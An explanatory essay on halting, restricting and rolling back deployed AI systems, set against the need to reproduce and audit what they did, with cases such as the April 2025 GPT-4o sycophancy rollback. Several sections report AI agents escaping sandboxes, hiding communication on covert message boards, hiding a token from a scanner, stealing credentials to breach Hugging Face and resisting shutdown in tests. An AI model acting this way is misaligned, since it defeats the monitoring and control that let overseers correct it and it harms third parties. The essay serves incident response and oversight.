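# Stopping and rolling back deployed AI systems with little disruption, and the conflict with reproducibility

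## The parts of a deployed AI system and the ways to correct it

A deployed AI system is a model plus the instructions, filters, serving software, memory, tools and data that shape what users get from it. Companies that run these systems sometimes have to halt them, limit them or restore an earlier version, often because a fault was discovered only after release. Each of these steps can disrupt the work of people who depend on the system, and can destroy what an auditor, accident investigator or scientist would need to repeat what the system did. The problem is to correct the system quickly, with little harm to its users, while preserving enough for someone to find out what went wrong.

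### The parts

The core of a deployed AI system is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model continues a text. The operator also places a system prompt before every conversation, containing written instructions that the user normally does not see. The operator can edit this prompt without retraining the model.

Safety classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for prohibited content. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, attaches them to most of its recent releases. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier declines a request, the customer can usually get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model. Classifiers can also be what distinguishes two products built on the same weights. According to the launch notice from AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business,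 Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Claude Fable 5 without the safety classifiers, and only a small group of customers may use it.

Routing software decides which model answers. When a biology classifier fires on Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable in biology and so less useful to someone with bad intentions. The head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could also switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). The model name on the screen is therefore weak evidence of which weights produced a given answer. Anthropic also apologised for safeguards that silently altered Fable 5's answers when a request looked like an attempt to copy the model, according to the trade site WinBuzzer (2026). Researchers had objected that hidden changes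 could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic replaced them with a visible switch to an older model.

Serving software runs the weights on the operator's machines and controls settings such as how random the answers are. Memory carries facts from one conversation into the next, and tools let the model search, run code or write to a database. Memory, databases and search indexes hold the system's state, the information that persists between uses. If an operator restores an old model, it will read the current memory. Logs record inputs and outputs and, ideally, which version of every other part was running at the time.

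The parts of a deployed system other than the weights may strongly affect its behaviour. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) tested two OpenAI models on the ChatGPT website and through the API, the interface by which other programs call a model. A third model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusions, in 20-turn conversations with 14 different openings. OpenAI's documentation presents the API versions as the ones behind the website, but GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, and on the website it referred the user to outside help about 40 times as often. The ratios are rough because each condition had only 14 conversations, and the researchers had to assume that the weights were the same. Even so, an evaluator who tested only the API would have badly misjudged how GPT-4o behaved on the website.

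### Who controls them

When a laboratory hosts its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it controls all these parts and can change any of them for all users at once. A business that calls the model through the API controls some of them itself, since it writes its own system prompt, connects its own tools and can keep its own logs.

Resale through a cloud company divides control differently. On Bedrock, Amazon's resale service, Amazon takes delivery of the model and copies the provider's software into accounts that the provider cannot enter, according to AWS's *Data protection* page. The provider therefore sees no logs, prompts or outputs, and has no record to examine if something goes wrong. The customer may have none either, because one of AWS's retention settings writes nothing to durable storage. This setting is good for privacy but leaves an investigator with only what the customer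 saved. AWS separately advises customers to switch on logging of inputs and outputs.

Some resold models are still run by their developer, so a customer has to check who operates the service. In a second Amazon offering, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the whole stack and sets the usage limits, according to a comparison by AWS. Anthropic also runs the Claude models in Microsoft's Foundry service, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn. Particular safety functions can differ between services too. At first, Anthropic offered automatic retry on an older model after a classifier block only on its own API and on Claude Platform on AWS, not on Bedrock.

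Fable 5 was also an exception to Bedrock's rule about data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use the model only if they let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. Anthropic defended this as necessary for catching new kinds of attack. Three days after the launch, on 12 June 2026, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a US export control directive. On Bedrock, therefore, the cloud company cuts off access at the laboratory's request. By September, AWS (2026) had announced that eligible customers will be able to use such models while keeping the data in a cloud environment they control.

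Once a developer lets people download the weights, it loses nearly all of this control. Anyone with a copy chooses the prompt, filters and tools, and can keep running the model after the developer withdraws it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with the most capable models, excludes models with downloadable weights because the limits it proposes would be "largely unenforceable". Downloadable weights are convenient for scientists, because a file on their own disk does not change unless they change it.

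### Corrections, reproduction and audit

A shutdown ends all use of a system or model, temporarily or permanently. A pause is a shutdown that the operator intends to lift once stated conditions are met. A restriction leaves the system running but limits who may use it, how much, with which functions or for what purposes. A rollback replaces the current version of the system, or of one part of it, with an earlier one. A fallback does the work while the system is unavailable, and may be another model, simpler software or people. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to define fallbacks for their customers before any incident, because an operator who knows that customers have no alternative will hesitate to act. They also count destroying the model and its components as the most extreme form of shutdown, and this would prevent later examination.

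A rollback restores an earlier snapshot, which is a fixed, identified copy of a model or of a whole system configuration. Customers pin a snapshot when they call it by name instead of using whatever version is current. For example, OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-11-20 is a snapshot, but the GPT-4o in ChatGPT was not, because OpenAI kept changing it under the same name.

Reproducing what an AI system did can mean at least two things. Exact reproduction means getting the same output from the same input, token for token, where a token is a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Statistical reproduction means getting the same behaviour at about the same rate over many runs. It is often the more realistic aim, because outputs can vary between runs even when nothing has changed, but it can also fail. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared their results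 with those an existing benchmark had published in August, using the same 14 openings. In August, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by roughly ten to one. In October, helpful behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by about as much. Sam Paech, a co-author of the study, created the benchmark, and the study reused much of its software. Differences in procedure may still explain some of the gap, but GPT-4o's results were about the same in both tests, so a change on OpenAI's side is the more likely explanation.

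In an audit, someone other than the system's operators examines what the system did and why. An audit can be done with or without a reproduction. Auditors can use logs, training records and internal messages to determine why a company released a faulty model without rerunning it, and even a perfect rerun would not show who approved the release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which by OpenAI's count had 500 million users a week. OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness between its launch in May 2024 and 2 May 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, a week after the April update had reached all users, explains in unusual detail how the company makes such updates.

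Engineers train a base model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The relative weights of the signals determine how the assistant behaves. For the April update, the engineers added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when they tested it alone, but OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy means flattery and agreement regardless of merit, which users tend to reward.

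OpenAI's tests were also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a candidate model on prepared sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their responses with those of everyone else. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model just trained towards winning approval ought to do well on a test that measures approval, so the good result was almost worthless as evidence about sycophancy. A larger test with the same measures would presumably have given the same result with more statistical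 confidence.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews by The New York Times with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate, known internally as HH, too eager to validate the user, and opened a channel to discuss its sycophancy. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Only an audit of the internal messages could show which account is right. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to its metrics than to the testers' concerns.

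The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early usage and complaints. Some complaints were comic, such as one about ChatGPT encouraging a user's "soggy cereal cafe". Others were more serious. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports, including one that ChatGPT said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and heard radio signals through the walls. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update.

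To correct the problem, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and began rolling back to an earlier version of the model on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours "to manage stability", in the company's words, and to avoid introducing new faults across the deployment. Free users got the old version back first, and The Decoder (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying users would follow later on Tuesday 29 April.

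The prompt change could take effect while the faulty weights were still in use for all users, and OpenAI credits it with removing much of the harm, though it gave no figures. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, compared the old and new wording, which a hacker had extracted from the system. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The new instruction only counteracted the model's tendency to flatter. Removing that tendency required replacing the weights, which took longer.

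Even the slower step removed only part of the sycophancy. OpenAI did not name the version it restored, and published accounts disagree. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the Times that it was GG, a release from late March, and that the company chose not to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. An article from DeepLearning.AI, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, says OpenAI restored the November 2024 snapshot. The Times account is more likely because it rests on people inside the company. It also fits OpenAI's reference to the "previous" version, since Wu documents a ChatGPT update on 27 March.

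The configuration of ChatGPT that caused the complaints, new weights with the old prompt, was in general use for about three days, until late Sunday. For some hours after that, ChatGPT ran the new weights with a new prompt. During the rollback different users had different systems, and from Tuesday everyone had older weights with a prompt that OpenAI did not publish. Each correction was reasonable, but each replaced the system that an investigator outside OpenAI would have wanted to test.

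The prompt change immediately confused outsiders about what had caused the flattery. An OpenAI employee announced the change by saying that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and Willison at first blamed the "vibe" line. He corrected himself after OpenAI confirmed that the line was not the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap. The Georgetown brief, written by four former technologists of US government agencies, still gave the system-message explanation three months later. A simple experiment would have settled the question by running the old and new weights, each with the old and new prompts, and comparing how often the four combinations flattered a user with a bad idea. This would have been an ordinary statistical reproduction, but nobody outside the company had both sets of weights needed to do it.

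OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to turn the improved ChatGPT version into a dated model. According to Wu, it never issued a snapshot of the later GPT-4o, and in February 2026 it removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name developers had used to call the current ChatGPT version. OpenAI could still investigate the fault after the rollback. That same week, its teams examined what had gone into HH and traced the fault to the weight they had given to user approval. Outsiders have only the company's summary, and the Georgetown researchers asked what exactly OpenAI had changed and what tests had shown that the changes worked.

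People hold three broad views of what an operator should do in such cases. Some want a dangerous system shut down completely and immediately, because partial measures prolong exposure to the danger. Others prefer to correct it in proportion to the fault, using limits and staged rollbacks that spare unaffected users. A third group gives priority to keeping old versions and records usable, so that the fault can still be understood after it is corrected. These views overlap, and an operator could combine them, but their supporters disagree on four questions: how much a shutdown or a forced change of model disrupts users, whether a rollback restores the earlier behaviour, whether anyone can reproduce past behaviour, and whether an operator must secure the evidence before it intervenes.

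## The case for an immediate and complete stop

The main reason to stop a whole system at once is that, early in an incident, nobody knows what is wrong with it. An operator who blocks one function or one group of users assumes that the fault lies there, which may be little more than a guess in the first hours. The first public explanation of GPT-4o's flattery misled outsiders about the cause. A complete stop requires only good evidence that something is seriously wrong. Investigators can then take as long as they need to find the cause, because the stopped system does no further harm.

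O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the point with an invented case. Attackers use a leaked model to defeat the filters on a company's hosted model, which starts giving out dangerous biological information. The company considers keeping the service open for customers it has already vetted, but decides against it because the leaked model could also help attackers break into those customers' accounts. The case shows how a limit can depend on an assumption that the incident has undermined, though it cannot show how often this would happen because it is fictional.

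The case for stopping immediately is stronger when the system acts quickly. An AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to work through a task in many steps, can take hundreds of actions before engineers finish reading the first alert.

O'Brien and colleagues point to emergency shutdowns in nuclear power, finance and lifts. When a reading such as pressure leaves its permitted range, a reactor's protection system inserts control rods into the core and ends the chain reaction within seconds, whatever caused the reading. Stock exchanges halt trading after a preset fall in prices. Article 12 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 also requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue. The comparison is imperfect, because reactor designers know which quantities to watch, while nobody has an equally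 good measure of whether a language model is misbehaving. This makes it harder to decide when to stop an AI system, but it also makes a quick diagnosis less likely.

### A decision not to stop

The best evidence for this view comes from an internal test system at OpenAI, not from a product. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability.

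OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff could have intervened two weeks earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through an internal server that supplied software packages. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, and they kept using those rights until 4 July, when their traffic made the server unavailable.

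On 5 July OpenAI discovered the break-in, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days it also blocked the vulnerable routes and limited the kinds of request agents could make. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt server, and by that afternoon they had a new message board that used folder names as messages. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the original message board or why it mattered.

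This is strong evidence against relying on partial limits, but it also weakens the case for stopping immediately. OpenAI had interrupted the evaluations, but it restarted them after an incomplete diagnosis, which led to the breach. A stop on 27 June, followed by the same two-day repair, might have ended the same way. It would probably still have helped, because the research model behind most of the attack went through training while the message board and the internet access were open. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour.

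Responders also had so little time that an investigation most companies would consider quick was too slow. On 11 July an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, and 29 minutes later agents were sharing Hugging Face credentials on the message board. In less than two days they had downloaded private source code. The alert that finally led OpenAI to act came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Within three hours, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Within five hours, they had taken control of a host machine and created a new administrator account.

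Customers' systems would probably not fail in quite this way. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt.

### The steps of a complete stop

Suppose a company hosts AI agents that work on customers' tasks for minutes or days, with access to the customers' files, accounts and databases. Cutting the power to the data centre, which O'Brien and colleagues include among the forms of shutdown, would be quick and take fewer steps than an orderly stop. But it would leave the customers' systems in whatever state the agents had reached, and it would not affect copies of the model elsewhere.

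The operator begins by refusing new requests at the gateway where all traffic enters. The refusal should be an explicit error that customers' software can recognise, since a program that treats the stop as a network fault will keep retrying instead of switching to its fallback. The operator must also cancel queued and scheduled tasks. OpenAI did something similar on 20 July, when it made the ExploitGym evaluation fail whenever anyone tried to run it and removed it from the index of available tests.

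For sessions already in progress, the operator can end them at once or drain them, letting them finish while no new ones start. Draining works well for ordinary web servers, where a request lasts a second or two, but it could let a faulty agent with a long task go on doing damage for days. Some models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests, according to Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance*, so the control that ends a session should be out of the model's reach.

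Ending a session may not end what the session started, because agents can launch programs, open accounts and collect keys. The operator also has to revoke credentials. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by models, shut down six computing units launched by models, and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. Revoking the keys the operator issued may not be enough. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves a new administrator credential. Other credentials belong to outsiders, who have to replace them themselves. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen ones before OpenAI got in touch.

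A complete stop also has to cover copies of the model. On a resale service such as Bedrock, the developer has to ask the cloud company to cut off access. The developer also has its own copies, including checkpoints (versions saved during training), and other models derived from the faulty one. OpenAI stopped training and using such derived models on 25 July, five days after it began to contain the incident.

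A stop has to leave the agents' unfinished work in a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm and no dangerous task is left half done. Halting the machine may not achieve this. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends and needs cooling for a long time. A trading firm that cancels its orders still holds the shares it has bought. An agent that stops halfway through a batch of payments may leave some people unpaid, and if someone restarts the whole batch, others may be paid twice.

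Designers can prevent much of this by dividing tasks into steps that either complete or have no effect, and by having the software record each completed step outside the model. The operator can then give every customer a list of open tasks, although it may not be able to undo completed actions, such as sent emails. Some tasks are more dangerous to interrupt than to finish, and a person has to take those over before the session ends. An operator that has not identified these tasks beforehand is unlikely to do so during an emergency.

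Finally, the operator checks that nothing is still running. By 23 July OpenAI's teams had reported that all work with the affected family of research models had ended and that the weights were locked. On 29 July they found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been handling a small amount of traffic. The shutdown took nine days even though OpenAI controlled all the machines involved. The check should use evidence independent of the teams reporting the shutdown, such as network traffic, processor use and attempts to log in with revoked credentials.

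### Automatic and manual triggers

Software can trigger a stop when a measurement crosses a threshold, or a person can decide to stop the system. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where failures develop quickly, or where a company has committed in advance to act at a threshold and might otherwise be tempted not to. They also want manual triggers for faults that the monitoring misses and for cases that need careful thought.

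An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 showed how automatic and manual stops can interfere with each other. During a training run, an agent found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. People seem to have taken the lack of an automatic stop as a sign that the run could continue.

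OpenAI had announced a rule against such delays a month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The most serious alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams together. If the teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would have needed a positive reason to continue the 27 June run, which they had let continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the September alert belonged to the most serious class, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation when nobody responds to the alert.

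False alarms sometimes trigger automatic stops, and the monitoring behind those stops takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. If a single alarm could shut down a service with millions of users, an attacker could cause an outage by triggering it. It therefore seems best to let software end individual sessions and to let people decide whether to stop the whole service, with a short deadline for them to justify keeping it running.

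### Who may order a stop

A company may not have settled who can order a stop until an incident forces it to decide. In June the decision at OpenAI fell to on-call staff. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a single owner for the whole process, such as a security operations centre, a team that watches for threats around the clock. There is a good argument for letting fairly junior staff order a stop but only senior staff approve a restart, since a mistaken stop is usually easier to correct than a mistaken restart.

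An organisation can stop its own use of a system. The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. When these rules take effect, Article 14 will require developers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Article 26 will require the organisation using the system to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank could then halt its credit-scoring system without the developer's permission, but this would not affect any other bank.

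For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Before making a request, it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, so this power is better suited to a lasting defect than to an agent that is currently breaking into computers.

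California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. Developers would have had to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but that risk would not have exempted them from having the capability.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the American state laws that did pass, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. As described there, neither law lets the state order a shutdown. China's emergency guidelines for generative AI services, issued in September 2025, also focus on providers, who should monitor their systems and prepare for, respond to and recover from incidents.

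Governments have tried other legal routes. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after a US export control directive. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Florida has asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies before the case is decided. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, the state's demands include a ban on developing new models without additional safeguards. Such a ban might leave existing products running. In an incident that unfolds within hours, the developer, the cloud companies that resell its models and individual customers will in practice decide whether to stop a system.

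### How OpenAI's pauses began and ended

OpenAI paused parts of its own work at least three times in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the pause of an internally deployed model that could work alone for very long periods. In one task, the model was instructed to post results only on Slack, an internal chat service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on the public code site GitHub. In another task, it split an access token into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

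OpenAI withdrew access and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has checked it. Engineers then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited internal access.

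The evidence for restarting was rather weak. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on a machine, and it did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI also wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed, but its observations were evidently incomplete. On 20 July, the day it published this statement, it found evidence that its agents had been involved in the break-in at Hugging Face a week earlier.

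The Hugging Face breach led to a much broader pause. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one, prioritizing safety and alignment research. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products had continued.

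After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. OpenAI decided to restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap in the network restrictions and doing more red-teaming, in which people or AI agents attack a system to find its weaknesses. It gave up training the model involved.

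The pause ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had tasked teams of agents with escaping its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. If it had closed only the gap from September, it would have restarted with the other routes still open, much as it did on 7 July.

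The public had to rely on OpenAI's word for most of this. The company set the conditions, decided it had met them and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, disclosed the restart only on 23 October. The day before, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. O'Brien and colleagues' toolkit includes a moratorium that lasts until an independent review approves the system's return. OpenAI's published conditions did not require outside approval for any of these restarts.

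These pauses also provide little evidence about how a stop would affect customers. The phrase "inference with tool-use", used in September, could have included customers' use, but OpenAI referred only to "internal inference" when it announced the restart. The disruption fell mostly on OpenAI itself, through delayed research.

### The cost of stopping

Stopping a popular service is certain to harm its users immediately, while the harm it is meant to prevent may not be occurring. Let C be the harm per hour from a stop, H the harm per hour that a real fault would do, and p the probability that the fault is real. If the stop would end the harm from the fault, it is justified when p is greater than C/H. For a fault that would do a hundred times as much harm as the stop, a probability just above 1% is enough. For a fault that would do only twice as much, the operator should be more than 50% sure,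 and will reasonably want to investigate first.

On 27 June a stop would only have interrupted a test run, so C was small and very little suspicion would have justified stopping. C is far higher for a widely used product. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model could break customers' applications and, in some industries, cause deaths. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, but neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. The developer may also hesitate because it could lose customers to competitors that keep running. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may have to support companies that stop.

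Supporters of complete stops can reply that much of C depends on preparation. If every critical customer has a working fallback, C falls, and the operator can act on weaker evidence. O'Brien and colleagues also want contracts to state that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model, so that customers plan for it. However, the fallback must not share the fault. An older version of the same model may have the same weakness, so O'Brien and colleagues also allow for withdrawing earlier versions when nobody knows whether they are safe.

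Drills can show whether the preparations work. An operator could stop the service for a few minutes at a quiet time, measure how long each step takes and see which customers' software switches to its fallback. A drill might well have revealed that OpenAI's automatic stop did not work, or that its list of running checkpoints was incomplete. But drills also disrupt customers, and a five-minute test would not show whether a hospital could manage without the system for a week.

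Even with good preparation, a complete stop will not always be the best choice. When GPT-4o began flattering its users, a complete stop would have taken ChatGPT's default model away from everyone, even though a prompt change and a rollback were both available.

### Weights that people have downloaded

A developer cannot shut down copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so SB 1047 required a full shutdown only of models and derivatives that the developer still controlled.

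Some control may remain with the companies that host these models for others. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways of monitoring, checking or restricting models in use, and found that the technology for fifteen was already in commercial production. Users can remove restrictions inside a model by training it further, but restrictions on the hosting platform can survive this. A cloud company could therefore refuse to run a model that its developer had withdrawn. The assessment assumes that the host cooperates, and it does not cover models that people run on their own computers. Ansari considers none of the methods adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself.

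This objection does not weaken the case for stopping a hosted model, but it makes releasing weights a much more serious decision. A release can also reduce the value of stopping other companies' models, because people who want to misuse a hosted model's dangerous ability can switch to a downloadable model that has the same ability.

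## The case for partial limits and staged rollback

Stopping a service with millions of users does so much harm that an operator will want strong evidence first, and may spend days collecting it. A narrower correction does less harm, so the operator can make it on weaker evidence and therefore sooner. It also leaves the system working for people the fault does not affect.

As with a complete stop, the decision to limit a system depends on p, the probability that the fault is real, and H, the harm per hour that a real fault would do. If a limit does harm c per hour and prevents a share e of the fault's harm, it is better than doing nothing when p is greater than c/(eH). Suppose, for illustration, that the fault would do 200 units of harm an hour, a complete stop 100 and a limit 5, and that the limit would prevent 60% of the fault's harm. By the rule for a complete stop, the operator should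 be more than 50% sure that the fault is real before stopping everything, but a probability of just over 4% is enough to justify the limit.

Anthropic acted on a suspicion of this kind in September 2025. A change to the software that picks each next token had damaged answers from Claude Haiku 3.5. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), engineers could not reproduce the fault on another model, Sonnet 4, despite extensive investigation, but rolled the change back there too as a precaution. Users would have lost very little if the suspicion had been wrong. It is hard to imagine Anthropic shutting down Sonnet 4 on the same evidence.

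### Five classes of correction

O'Brien and colleagues sort the corrections open to a developer into five classes. A developer can limit who uses a model by blocking known abusers or by keeping an allowlist of approved users who retain access when others lose it. Anthropic has something close to an allowlist for security work. People whose legitimate defensive work triggers its cyber safeguards can apply to a verification programme, according to an Anthropic help page.

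Frequency limits cap how much people use the model, for example the number of prompts they may send in an hour. Capability or feature limits include filters that block outputs resembling malware or the genome of a virus. A developer can also limit uses, for instance by forbidding customers to build the model into self-driving cars, but it can enforce this only if it knows who its customers are and what they do. The fifth class is shutdown, such as removing the model from the market.

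O'Brien and colleagues treat rollback to an earlier model mainly as a fallback for customers who would otherwise lose service, not as a class of its own. They also expect developers to combine the classes. For example, a company could remove fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further, for everyone except outside auditors, who would keep access to the full model for their tests.

One of their invented scenarios shows a partial limit working. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. AI agents built on the model used to run out of prompts several minutes into each hour, but now they can work continuously, and start-ups sell them to the public. Journalists then discover that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise the government of a small country. Other agents, controlled by unknown people, are trying to steal trade secrets about American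 computer chips.

The company restores the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers it has already approved, such as emergency services and energy firms. It notifies all customers by email and through the API portal, and contacts safety-critical customers it has not approved to discuss alternative systems. It also informs government agencies and other developers. Over several months, it identifies the attackers, adds restrictions and tracking, and then lifts the cap.

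The cap is a sensible choice because the company knows which change made the agents dangerous and can reverse it. But it is broader than it looks, because every start-up selling agents loses a working product for months, although nearly all have done nothing wrong. The attackers can still run their agents for a few minutes each hour, and might get more time by opening more accounts.

### Testing a new version on live traffic

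An operator can apply narrow corrections quickly only if engineers have built the system to allow them. Many of the techniques come from ordinary web services, and several are first used at release, when faults tend to appear. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a handbook chapter for engineers, reports that new program versions and settings changes trigger most of the company's incidents.

In a shadow deployment, the operator sends the same requests to the old and new versions, records the new version's answers and shows users only the old version's. Alenezi (2026) explains in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* that developers test on live traffic because offline evaluations cannot fully predict how a model will behave in use.

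A shadow exposes no user to a bad answer, but the operator pays to run two models on every copied request. Google warns that copying traffic is often harder to set up than a staged release and works poorly when the versions share state. If both use the same cache, for example, the duplicate requests make the cache look more effective than it is. With chatbots, the user's next message responds to the old version's answer, so a shadow could reveal flattery in a single reply, but not a user and a new model drawing each other into a delusion over 20 turns. An operator also cannot let a shadow agent send real emails or make real payments, so the test will miss faults that appear only with real tools.

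In a staged release, which Google calls canarying, the operator gives the new version a small share of traffic, compares it with the old version on the rest, and widens the share if no fault appears. In Google's example, a new version that fails on 20% of its requests receives 5% of the traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail. The operator has to record errors separately for each version, because an overall rate of 1% could be mistaken for normal variation.

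An invented example shows how much a limited release can help with a rare fault. A new version of a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 1,000, and the service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, each from a different user. The chance that n requests include no harmful answer is 0.999 to the power n, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 requests, so a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one. A release to 1% of traffic handles 10,000 requests a day and reaches 3,000 after about 7.2 hours, by which time about 3 users have received a harmful answer. If the company instead releases the version to everyone and notices the fault after 48 hours, about 2,000 users have received one.

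Much of that difference comes from assuming that the company notices the fault more slowly in the full release. With equally good monitoring, a full release would reach 3,000 requests in just over four minutes, and would also have produced about 3 harmful answers by then. A staged release reliably limits the damage while people are still noticing, arguing and reacting. If they took 48 hours in both cases, the 1% release would expose about 20 users instead of 2,000.

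The example also assumes that the old version never gives harmful answers, so a single harmful answer reveals the fault. For a language model, the evidence is usually noisier. Suppose users already complain about 1% of the old version's answers, and the fault raises this to 1.1%. The company would need about 113,000 requests to the new version to have a 95% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 10,000 a day, that takes more than 11 days.

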